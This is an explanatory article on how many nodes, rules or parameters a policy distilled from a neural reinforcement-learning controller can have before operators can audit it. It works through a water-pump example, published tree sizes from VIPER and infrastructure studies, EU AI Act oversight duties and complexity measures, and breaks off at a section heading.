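# How large can a decision tree or rule set be before operators can no longer audit it?

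## What does it mean for an operator to audit a control policy?

A control policy, or controller, is a rule that gives an action for every state of the system it controls. A thermostat has a very small policy, in which the state is the room temperature and the action is to switch the heating on or off. Larger policies run pumps, traffic lights and power networks. Engineers can write these policies by hand or obtain them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their effects and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time.

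Reinforcement learning often produces a neural controller, a policy in the form of a neural network. The network turns measurements into an action through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) write that such networks have thousands to millions of parameters (adjustable numbers), whose complex interactions make direct inspection difficult. They argue that nobody can deploy these controllers under strict regulatory or safety constraints unless a human operator can readily inspect the policy. They assume this rather than show it, but many researchers share the assumption and convert neural controllers into decision trees, rule sets or formulas so that people can check them.

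An operator supervises the running system and must step in when it goes wrong. To audit a policy is to examine it well enough to predict what it will do, find its faults and judge whether it is fit for use. These are distinct abilities, as even a very small example shows.

### A pump, a tank and five nodes

Imagine a pump that fills a village water tank. Its controller receives two measurements, the level of the tank and the current price of electricity, and it can run the pump or stop it. The policy has two tests:

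- Test 1: is the tank less than 40 per cent full? If yes, run the pump. If no, go to test 2.
- Test 2: does electricity cost less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour? If yes, run the pump. If no, stop the pump.

This is a decision tree, a policy made of yes-or-no tests that lead to an action. Each test or action is a node, and the nodes that hold actions are called leaves. This tree has five nodes: two tests and three leaves. Its depth, the largest number of tests on any path, is two. If the tank is 55 per cent full and power costs 22 cents, the answer to both tests is no, and the pump stops.

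Both tests are axis-parallel, meaning each compares one variable with a threshold. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, for example "is the level plus twice the price below 70?" When power is at 5 cents, this test runs the pump if the level is below 60 per cent, and at 20 cents only if it is below 30 per cent. An oblique test can describe more behaviour in one node, but the reader has to do arithmetic to work out what that behaviour is.

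The same policy can be written as if-then rules. In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the action, as in "if the level is below 40, run; otherwise, if the price is below 10, run; otherwise stop". In a rule set, the order does not matter and several rules may apply at once. With a level of 35 and a price of 6, both of the rules for running apply, and they agree. Where rules disagree, the designer has to add a way to settle the conflict, and the reader has to know it. A symbolic policy is a mathematical formula over the measured variables. A pump with adjustable speed might use speed = 0.02 × (90 − level), where speed is a fraction of full speed, limited to between zero and one. At 65 per cent full, the pump runs at half speed.

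Engineers usually get decision trees for real plants by distillation rather than writing them by hand. Distillation means training a simpler policy to imitate a neural network that already performs well. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The network first controls a simulated system, and the program records each state it reaches together with the network's action. A standard fitting algorithm then grows a tree that reproduces those pairs as closely as it can. Next, the tree controls the simulation. Its errors lead to states that the network never visited, so the program looks up the network's action in each of those states, adds the new pairs to the record and fits another tree. The program repeats this loop a fixed number of times.

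One version of the procedure gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would do a lot of harm. The weight of a state s is w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the future reward from s if the network chooses every action, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if action a is taken first and the network chooses every action after it. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in s. For the pump, the weight would be high at 99 per cent full, where running spills water, and low at 60 per cent, where either action does little harm.

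A decision tree distilled from a neural network is a different policy from the network. Kohler and colleagues found that their distilled policies almost always matched the original on simple control tasks but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. If the network runs the plant, an operator who reads the tree is auditing an approximation, and the tree doesn't show where the two differ. Topin and colleagues avoid this gap by training so that the learned policy is exactly a tree from the start.

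### Four tasks

Tracing one decision means starting from a state and following the tests to an action, as in the example with 55 per cent and 22 cents. Anyone who can compare two numbers can do it.

Describing the whole policy takes more work, because the reader has to combine the paths. Here one sentence is enough: the pump runs when the tank is below 40 per cent or power is cheap, and otherwise stays off.

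Finding a fault is harder still, and this tree has one. Each of its tests is sensible, but it lacks a test to stop the pump as the tank fills while power is cheap. On ordinary nights the price may rise before the tank is full, so the plant could run for months without trouble. If the price then stays low for two days over a windy holiday weekend, the tank overflows. A person could trace a hundred decisions correctly and miss the fault, unless one of them combined a nearly full tank with cheap power. They could even recite the one-sentence description and miss it, because the description doesn't mention overflowing and they would have to think of that risk themselves.

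An operator can look for the overflow systematically by checking, for each leaf that runs the pump, whether any test on the path to it puts an upper limit on the level. This tree has two such leaves. The path to one caps the level at 40 per cent, and the path to the other has no cap. In a tree with 500 such leaves, the operator would have to check 500 paths, and would still only have covered the one fault they thought of. Another fault can't be found by checking decisions one at a time, because it arises from a run of decisions and the tank's response to them. When power is expensive, the pump starts just below 40 per cent, lifts the level to 40, stops, and starts again moments later as the village draws water. These frequent starts wear out the motor. Whether the overflow is a fault also depends on the rest of the plant. If a float switch cuts off the pump at 95 per cent, the missing cap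 is harmless.

The last task is diagnosing unexpected behaviour during an incident by reasoning backwards from an action to its causes. Suppose the operator finds the pump running with the tank 97 per cent full. If power costs 22 cents, the tree cannot have produced that action from correct readings. Either a measurement is wrong or the pump is not responding to its command, and the operator should send someone to check the equipment. If power costs 6 cents, the policy calls for the pump to run, so the equipment may be working properly and replacing the level sensor could waste a night. The two situations look the same on the screen, so the operator must know the policy to tell them apart.

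The example shows only that an operator can be able to do some of these tasks but not others. A trained operator could probably do all four with a five-node tree, and experiments are needed to measure how quickly people lose each ability as trees grow.

### Two senses of simulatability

Part of auditing a policy is simulatability, which is how easily a person can work through a model by hand. Most later work relies on a distinction Lipton (2016) drew in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He wrote that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. His more practical test was whether a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A decision tree can pass the second test and fail the first, because the total number of nodes may grow much faster than the path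 from the top of the tree to a leaf. Lipton therefore proposed two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output.

A full tree of depth d has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes. At depth 10 that makes 2,047 nodes, but working out one decision takes only ten comparisons. Another level adds one comparison to each decision and roughly doubles the tree, to 4,095 nodes. Anyone can therefore follow any single decision of such a tree, even if nobody knows what the tree does as a whole.

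Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he thought the limits of human cognition restricted how much people could disagree about it. He concluded that neither trees nor rule systems are inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than a deep tree. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules. Even if each rule is simple, a very large number of them can prevent a person from working out the decision mentally. Topin and colleagues also accept a size condition, calling only "sufficiently small" trees simulatable, but they don't give a number.

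The way these abilities are tested affects the findings. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that asked two kinds of question about mathematical formulas and counted the answers to each separately. Some questions asked for the formula's output, which is tracing. Others asked how the formula behaves when one variable moves through an interval, which is much closer to what an operator would ask about a slowly filling tank. Kohler and colleagues use a proxy for each of Lipton's senses instead of testing people: the time taken to compute one action, and the size of the policy in bytes.

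None of this covers fault-finding or incident diagnosis. Lipton discussed models that make predictions from data and left reinforcement learning aside. Unlike those predictions, a controller's action affects its next input, because it changes the tank. A reader can therefore follow every path correctly and still miss the rapid switching at 40 per cent. Both senses of simulatability are best treated as conditions that help with an audit but are not enough to complete one.

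### Who is reading, and for how long

"Reasonable time" also depends on who is auditing. The engineer who builds the controller can typically spend days or weeks on it, has a simulator, and can change the policy. Engineers want to know where the policy fails and which part to alter. A regulator who approves the controller may also have weeks, but has other applications waiting and checks requirements fixed in advance, such as whether a pump can ever run when the tank is above 95 per cent. Formal verification can answer such questions by proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a policy satisfies a stated property in every case covered. Topin and colleagues list the possibility of such proofs as an advantage of trees.

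When an alarm sounds, an operator may have two minutes to work out what the controller will do next, why it is acting as it is, and whether to take over, while also dealing with three other alarms. A proof that the pump never runs when the measured level is above 95 per cent is little help if the level sensor has failed, because the proof covers only the sensor reading, not the actual water level. Operators can study the policy beforehand, in training or on a quiet shift, but they have to remember what they learned when the alarm sounds. A finding that engineers can work through a tree of a given size in an afternoon is therefore weak evidence that operators can use it during an alarm.

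The operator's job is harder in infrastructure, because controllers there affect each other. Suppose the pump draws from a reservoir, and a second controller closes the reservoir's outlet valve whenever the level falls below 20 per cent. Over the same windy weekend, the pump runs without a break, the reservoir drains, the valve shuts and the pump runs dry. Both controllers followed their rules, but the operator sees a closed valve and a pump alarm, and has to decide whether the valve caused the trouble or reacted to it. An operator who knows that cheap power keeps the pump running at any tank level can work this out, but understanding the valve alone is not enough. Ten controllers make 45 pairs that might interact in this way.

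### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already describes part of the operator's task. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

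The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it, so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of available tools and methods;
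- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Detecting and addressing anomalies is close to diagnosing incidents. Understanding capacities and limitations is similar to describing the policy, though a good manual might be enough to meet that requirement. The ability to trace a decision is not listed.

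Whether the village pump falls under the article depends on its function. *Recital 55* of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Safety components directly protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples to accompany draft guidelines, includes a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic and an AI pressure sensor in a water network, but excludes a system that optimises a power grid by forecasting demand. On that reading, a pump controller that guards against loss of pressure would probably be in scope, but one that only saves electricity might well not be. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because no direct link connects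 the system to the harm, though it acknowledges that the system's errors could mislead others and affect grid stability. This exclusion matters for interacting controllers because an operator would have trouble diagnosing harm that one system causes through another.

The duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products such as lifts. The Commission names critical infrastructure among the areas with the earlier date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers controllers already in service by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended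 for public authorities.

Article 14 sets no maximum number of nodes, rules or parameters, and it does not require that anyone be able to read the model. A provider could try to meet it with a tree of five nodes, a tree of five thousand, or a neural network with good monitoring tools and a stop button. Harmonised technical standards might have made the wording more concrete, but they were late, and Legal 500 reports that the delay was one reason for the postponement.

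## How large are the trees and rule sets that match neural controllers?

The AI Act does not specify how large a policy can be, so in practice the size depends on how many nodes a tree needs to perform as well as the neural network it replaces. Published figures range from three nodes for balancing a pole to nearly ten thousand for a simulated running robot, and from about two hundred to about four thousand for computer networks and power grids. Almost all of these figures come from simulators and test networks. The infrastructure studies did not test whether operators could read the trees, so they are evidence only of how much an operator would have to read.

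Papers report tree size in nodes, leaves or tests. A tree of yes-or-no tests with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes, so any one count gives the other two. Each leaf can also be written as one if-then rule whose conditions are the tests on the path to it, so a tree with 200 leaves can be written as 200 rules.

### VIPER and its Pong tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which several later methods build on. The researchers wanted trees mainly for formal verification, because a computer can check a small tree much faster than a neural network. VIPER is the weighted form of the distillation loop described earlier, in which the network supplies the right action for every state a tree reaches and the program fits the next tree to the growing record. In one test, on the Atari game Pong, each round added ten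 runs of the game to the record. The program then drew a training set in which heavily weighted states appeared more often and fitted a tree to it with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at the variable and threshold that best separate the actions. After 80 rounds, the program tested all the trees by having them play Pong and kept the best one.

The weighting distinguishes VIPER from DAgger, the older method it extends. Bastani and colleagues used a small example to show why a tree should not just copy the network as often as possible. In it, a policy that always goes left agrees with the network on almost every step but earns nothing, because it goes wrong at the one step that matters, while a policy that always goes right earns nearly the maximum despite disagreeing with the network much of the time. They also proved that, with the weighting, the worst-case loss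 of reward grows in proportion to the length of the task, provided the policy is accurate in the critical states, whereas DAgger's guarantee allows a loss that grows with the square of the length. However, the proof relies on a mathematical property that tree fitting lacks, so for trees the weighting is only a heuristic.

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the network scored a perfect 21. The smallest VIPER tree that broke even had 31 nodes, the smallest that scored 20 had 127, and the smallest that scored 21 had 769, so the last point required a tree six times as large. DAgger needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same three scores. Losing one point at Pong is harmless, so anyone who had to read the tree would probably choose the one with 127 nodes, but in a plant the extra 642 nodes might handle emergencies.

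Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) dispute the advantage over DAgger. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, they compared the two methods on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees with equal numbers of nodes performed about equally well. They suggest that the difference may come from the kind of network being copied, their use of oblique tests, or their limit on the number of leaves rather than the depth. The figure of 769 nodes is therefore best read as the size one method needed with one set of variables, not the size Pong requires.

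VIPER's trees for other tasks varied widely in size. Cart-pole, in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, needed only three nodes. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4 per cent less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). The tree for a simplified Pong had 31 nodes and played perfectly in testing, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and repaired the tree by adding a test at the top, which was simple because the tree was so small.

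A decision tree can need hundreds of nodes even for a task with two variables. In mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the controller sees only its position and velocity. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) copied a small network for this task into decision trees without VIPER's repeated rounds. Trees of depth 7 to 9, with 331 to 571 nodes, matched or slightly beat the network.

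### Computer networks, power grids and heating

The largest infrastructure trees are in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Its system, Metis, uses VIPER's loop and weighting, then prunes branches that add little accuracy for their size. Meng and colleagues applied it to Pensieve, a neural controller that uses 25 input variables to choose one of six picture quality levels for the next few seconds of an online video. Without pruning, the tree could reach 1,000 leaves. Cutting it to 200 leaves, or 399 nodes, lowered the viewer's quality score by less than 0.6 per cent.

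Meng and colleagues also converted AuTO, which schedules traffic inside a data centre. It has one controller for long transfers, with 143 inputs, and one for short transfers, with 700. They gave each tree 2,000 leaves, or 3,999 nodes, because AuTO has many more inputs than Pensieve. Performance stayed within 2 per cent of the original. They chose this size themselves, and smaller trees might have been good enough, because the trees' accuracy in copying the networks varied by no more than 10 per cent over a wide range of sizes, up to 5,000 leaves. They intended the pruning to suit what network operators can understand, but they did not ask operators to read the result. Their diagram of the Pensieve tree shows only the top four layers.

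While interpreting the Pensieve controller, they counted how often it chose each of its six quality levels and noticed that it almost never chose two of the middle ones. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always 2,850, but Pensieve alternated between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree had copied this fault, which someone reading its 200 leaves might easily have missed. They corrected it by adding more examples of the neglected levels to the training data, and the new tree did about 1 per cent better than the network on average.

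A more recent power-grid tree is much smaller. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a simulated grid of 14 substations. The controller relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects inside the substations, and it has 219 actions to choose from. They limited the tree to 100 leaves, and it reached that limit, for a total of 199 nodes. The tree is lopsided, with a depth of 18, whereas a balanced tree with 100 leaves would need a depth of only 7.

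This tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for its teacher, the neural network, and 3 for a controller that did nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was only partly trained and still chose somewhat randomly between actions it rated about equally, while the tree always chose the same action in a given situation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how large a tree would need to be to match a well-trained network. The researchers also trained a random forest, 100 trees that vote on the action. It had 190,628 nodes, almost a thousand times as many as the single tree, and also completed 59 episodes.

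One leaf near the top of the grid tree covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always reconfigures the same substation, so an operator who learned that path would know what the tree does in most such cases. The other 99 leaves cover the rest, and an operator diagnosing unexpected behaviour would probably need to know them. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as small enough to inspect directly, but this is their own judgement.

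Home heating controllers need smaller trees. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) distilled a heat-pump controller with four inputs (the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature) and five power levels. They credit Gokhale and colleagues (2024) with introducing this kind of distillation to energy control. Their trees had 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests, so the largest had 63 nodes. Their method grows a tree by extending whichever leaf differs most from the network, so some branches can be longer than others. With enough tests, these uneven trees came closer to the network's reward over a 14-day test than trees of the same size with every level filled. They assumed that fewer nodes make a tree easier to interpret and did not test this on people.

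### Formulas and short programs

Symbolic policies can be very short. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a program to drive a simulated racing car. The accelerator policy they found uses two of the 29 available sensors, the engine speed and the car's distance from the centre line of the track. Let e be a target engine speed minus the measured one. Then:

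acceleration = 3.97 × e + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of e) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)

The target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The whole accelerator policy contains six numbers. An engineer would recognise it as a PID controller, a standard design that reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Its behaviour also fits in a sentence: the car holds a steady engine speed and slows slightly when it is off-centre. But the current readings aren't enough to work out a decision, because the formula also depends on earlier ones.

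The short program did not perform as well as the neural network, but it could complete a lap, drove more smoothly, coped better with noisy sensors, and transferred more easily to unfamiliar tracks. It was short partly because Verma and colleagues had limited the search to PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. The search is much harder if nobody knows a suitable form in advance.

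Genetic programming requires less advance knowledge of the formula's form. It keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017), the search returns the best formula found at each level of complexity, so an engineer can see how much a longer formula would improve performance before choosing one. Evidence from large systems is scarce. Kohler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had tested both Verma's programs and the symbolic policies of Landajuela and colleagues (2021) only on toy problems.

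The table lists these sizes with the performance achieved at each. The node counts for Meng, Dahlin, Dmitruka and Van Puyvelde are for complete trees, including leaves.

| Task | Source | Policy | Size | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Bastani and colleagues | Axis-parallel tree | 3 nodes | Perfect score, as for the network |
| Simplified Pong | Bastani and colleagues | Axis-parallel tree | 31 nodes | Perfect score in testing, with a fault found later |
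| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | Axis-parallel tree | 769 nodes | 21 out of 21, as for the network |
| Half-cheetah | Bastani and colleagues | Axis-parallel tree | 9,757 nodes | 4,014, against 4,189 for the network |
| Mountain car | Dahlin and colleagues | Axis-parallel tree | 331 to 571 nodes | Equal to the network or slightly better |
| Eight Atari games | Kohler and colleagues (2024) | Tree with two-variable oblique tests | 64 nodes | Equal to the network or better on six games |
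| Video quality | Meng and colleagues | Axis-parallel tree | 399 nodes | Less than 0.6% below the network |
| Data-centre traffic | Meng and colleagues | Two axis-parallel trees | 3,999 nodes each | Within 2% of the network |
| Power-grid switching | Dmitruka and Freivalds | Axis-parallel tree | 199 nodes | 59 episodes completed, against 37 for a partly trained network |
| Heat pump | Van Puyvelde and colleagues | Axis-parallel tree | 7 to 63 nodes | Approaches the network as nodes are added |
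| Car racing (accelerator) | Verma and colleagues | One condition and two formulas | 6 numbers | Completes a lap but scores below the network |

### Why trees grow

Axis-parallel trees grow large mainly because their tests can't represent a slanted boundary exactly. Suppose two variables, x and y, each run from 0 to 1, and the network takes one action when y is greater than x and another when it is not. The boundary between the two actions is the diagonal of a square. An axis-parallel tree can divide the square only with vertical and horizontal lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

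A tree can cut the square into k vertical strips, each 1/k wide, and give each strip one threshold on y, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree is then wrong in two triangles per strip. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²), and the 2k triangles have a total area of 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Each strip needs two leaves, one above its threshold and one below, so the tree has 2k leaves. An error of 1 per cent takes 25 strips and 50 leaves. An error of 0.1 per cent takes 250 strips and 500 leaves, or 999 nodes. No other arrangement of the same number of leaves has a smaller error. If the diagonal covers a horizontal distance ℓ inside a leaf, that leaf is wrong over an area of at least ℓ²/2, whichever action it assigns. The distances add to 1, so the total error is smallest when they are all equal, and with L leaves it is at least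 1/(2L), which the strips achieve. A tree with a single oblique test, "is y − x greater than 0?", reproduces the boundary exactly with three nodes.

The tree needs many more leaves when the boundary depends on more variables. If the boundary slants in all d variables, the tree has to divide d − 1 of them into k intervals each, which makes k^(d−1) columns, and set a threshold on the remaining variable in each column. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so the number of leaves grows roughly as (1/error)^(d−1). Reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many leaves with two variables and about a thousand times as many with four.

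Smoothly varying actions also require larger trees, because a leaf normally holds one fixed action. The adjustable pump with speed = 0.02 × (90 − level) slows steadily from full speed to a stop as the tank fills from 40 to 90 per cent. A tree has to approximate this in steps, and needs 50 leaves to keep the error within 1 per cent of full speed at every level. Both difficulties apply to the half-cheetah tree, since the robot's controller sets continuous forces from many measurements.

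Experiments support this account. INTERPRETER, a 2024 method from Kohler and colleagues, allows tests on the difference between two variables, such as whether the ball's height minus the paddle's height is below 3. Its trees matched the neural network on half-cheetah with at most 64 nodes, while VIPER used 9,757 on the same task. The two methods copied different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Dai, Chen and colleagues, also uses oblique trees, for emergency control in power systems.

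Kohler and colleagues also found that axis-parallel trees performed far worse than the network on Atari games, even with many nodes. VIPER still achieved a perfect score at Pong, likely because Bastani and colleagues gave its tree the ball's velocity as a variable. INTERPRETER received positions instead. To get a velocity from those, a tree must subtract an earlier position from the current one, which an axis-parallel test can't do. An engineer can therefore sometimes shrink a tree by adding a well-chosen measurement, but the operator then has to understand that measurement.

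### Tasks that need only a few nodes

The growth formula applies in full only when the boundary slants in every variable and the tree has to be accurate everywhere. If it applied to AuTO's controller, which has 700 inputs, the tree would be impossibly large. Many control tasks meet neither condition. INTERPRETER's trees outperformed their networks with as few as 16 nodes on simple control problems and on three Atari games, including Pong.

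Small trees are possible when few variables matter, as in the racing program that ignored 27 of its 29 sensors, or when the important variables have only a few values. Most splits in the grid tree test which of a substation's connection points a piece of equipment is attached to. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree performed well partly because these splits have no slanted boundary to approximate. It also helped that the network used a few actions far more often than the rest. Similarly, Meng and colleagues note that any sensible video controller chooses low quality whenever the connection is slow and little video is stored, so one leaf can cover many states.

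Whether a small tree can match a network also depends on how much harm small errors do in the task. In cart-pole, a push in the wrong direction usually does little harm because the controller can correct it a moment later. INTERPRETER's trees matched the network on half-cheetah and a swimming robot but failed on a hopping robot and a walking one. Kohler and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the hopper and the walker can fall over, which ends the run, while the other two cannot. In the same group's 2025 comparison, distilled policies also fell short on average on robots and Atari games, so very small trees succeed on some of these tasks but not all.

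The training method also affects tree size. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), which covers battery charging and discharging, reports that one controller's tree is deeper because that controller makes more complex decisions. A tree can therefore be large because the network is complicated rather than because the task is.

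A tree can also be small because the performance measure is easy to satisfy. The three-node cart-pole tree got a perfect score for keeping the pole above a certain height. When Bastani and colleagues required stability, meaning that the system settles at its target, neither their tree nor the network it copied met the requirement. They obtained a stable controller only by copying a different teacher and putting a formula in each leaf. That tree also had three nodes, but each contained more to read. In one scenario, the grid tree kept the power on for the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 120 per cent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the tree does not distinguish finely enough between similar states. If they are right, a tree that avoided the overload would probably need more than 199 nodes.

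## How is the complexity of a policy measured?

Most of the sizes given so far are node counts. They are easy to compute and show roughly how much an operator would have to read, but they are a poor guide to how long it takes to trace one decision. Researchers have proposed other measures for tracing time and for other parts of an audit. Which of two policies is simpler can depend on the measure used.

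### Nodes, leaves and depth

The number of nodes or leaves is the natural measure when a reader has to describe a whole policy. It also suits a search for faults in which the reader checks every leaf. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count leaves because the number stays the same however a programmer writes the tree as code.

Both counts can overstate a policy's complexity. Fitting algorithms sometimes split a node into two leaves with the same action, which adds nodes without changing the policy's behaviour. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows a cart-pole tree in which two tests don't affect the action. Ringer and Tokic merge leaves split in this redundant way when they prune. They also found that their cart-pole tree grew far larger than necessary whenever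 they allowed it to. A published node count may therefore reflect the researchers' size limit more than the difficulty of the task.

A tree's depth is the largest number of conditions an operator could have to check to trace one decision. Researchers often cap depth at a number from earlier work. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns short programs for scheduling jobs, sets a maximum depth of 4 because an earlier method did. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) criticises trees whose paths exceed five to nine conditions, a limit on human understanding that it takes from a 2000 publication. Even a tree with nine conditions per path can have 512 paths for an operator to learn.

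### A list and a tree with the same number of tests

Suppose two policies, a rule list and a balanced tree, each have 31 tests and 32 leaves, or 63 nodes. Every path in the tree has five tests.

The list has one leaf after each of its 31 tests and a second leaf after the last, so its mean path over leaves is (1 + 2 + … + 31 + 31)/32 = 527/32, or about 16.5 tests. That mean assumes that states reach every leaf equally often. If each rule instead matches half of the states that reach it, every state goes through the first test, half go on to the second and a quarter to the third, so the expected number of tests is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or almost exactly 2.

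| Measure | Rule list | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 63 | 63 |
| Leaves | 32 | 32 |
| Longest path | 31 | 5 |
| Mean path over leaves | 16.5 | 5 |
| Expected path, if each rule catches half of the remaining states | 2 | 5 |
| Expected path, if each rule catches a tenth of the remaining states | 9.6 | 5 |

If each rule in the 31-rule list matches a share p of the states that reach it, the expected path is (1 − (1 − p)^31)/p rules long. This is shorter than the tree's expected path when p is above about one fifth.

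In the halving case, an operator who only traces routine decisions would be better off with the list. But incidents tend to involve unusual states. About one state in 1,024 gets past the tenth rule and needs between 11 and 31 tests, which happens once or twice a day if the controller acts once a minute. The list is also harder to describe, since nobody can read rule 20 by itself, because it applies only when the first 19 rules do not. In the tree, an action never depends on more than five tests.

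### Weighting paths by the states that occur

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used expected path length to train neural networks. They fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions, ran a reference set of examples through the tree, and averaged the number of tests applied to each example. Penalising this average path length pushes the network towards behaviour that a tree with short paths can copy.

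They preferred average path length to a node count because simulating a model means stepping through the calculations for one prediction, which is what path length counts. A node count, they argued, might penalise an accurate tree that has short paths for most examples and more complex logic for a few outliers. This is reasonable for tracing predictions, but in a plant the outliers may be the emergencies. In the power-grid tree described earlier, the 99 less common leaves cover only 10.4 per cent of the samples, so even with paths of up to 18 tests they add at most 0.104 × 18, or about 1.9 tests, to the average.

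The result also depends on the reference set. Wu and colleagues took theirs from the training data. VIPER's training data contain extra copies of critical states, so an average over them would differ from an average over the states an operator sees on an ordinary shift. To weight paths by how often states occur in use, an engineer has to run the policy and count the visits. Ringer and Tokic count visits to each node and try to remove the least visited nodes first. They check the reward before accepting each cut, because some rarely visited nodes are crucial.

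A very short path can also mean that the tree contains little information. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees that classify mushrooms, with average path lengths of 1 and 6.1. The shorter tree tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. The paper judges the longer one more useful because it shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction. This judgement covers only two trees and was not tested with readers, but it fits the distinction between tracing and describing, because the one-test tree is trivial to trace but shows almost nothing about the network it copies.

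### Variables per test, operations and bits

All of these measures count every test equally. An axis-parallel test takes one comparison, while an oblique test on m variables takes m multiplications, m − 1 additions and one comparison, or 2m operations. Tracing a decision through an oblique tree of depth 3 with ten variables in each test therefore takes up to 60 operations, compared with 10 for an axis-parallel tree of depth 10. Yet the oblique tree is simpler by node count, since it has at most 15 nodes and the axis-parallel tree can have up to 2,047. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) think that small oblique trees with few variables are probably interpretable, but doubt that deep ones with many variables are.

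The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes a measure called runtime operation count, the number of arithmetic or logical steps a person must do mentally to get an output. It approximates the effort of tracing an output by hand and can be used to compare trees with formulas. However, it gives the same weight to multiplying 48.79 by 0.013 as to checking whether 55 is less than 40.

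*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes another measure, decision complexity, for comparing different kinds of model. It is the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction on a new case. For a linear formula, this is the number of variables, plus one if there is a constant term, and for a neural network it is the number of connections. For a tree, the paper counts every node. This doesn't fit the definition well, because a single prediction in the balanced tree above uses only five tests and one leaf, not all 63 nodes. In practice, the measure reflects how much there is to read in the whole model.

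Description length is the number of bits needed to write a policy down in an agreed code. Suppose the 31 tests choose among 8 variables and 16 thresholds, and the 32 leaves among 4 actions. Each test takes 3 + 4 = 7 bits and each leaf takes 2. One more bit per node marks it as a test or a leaf, so the total is 217 + 64 + 63 = 344 bits. The list and the balanced tree both take 344 bits, although a code used only for rule lists could leave out most of the 63 bits that describe the shape. Kohler and colleagues use a measure of this kind, size in bytes.

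Compressing a text makes it simpler by description length but can make it very hard to read. Bashir and colleagues print two C programs that list the subsets of a collection. The plain version has 13 lines, and the other, from a contest for deliberately unreadable code, has four.

### Length, nesting and operations in formulas

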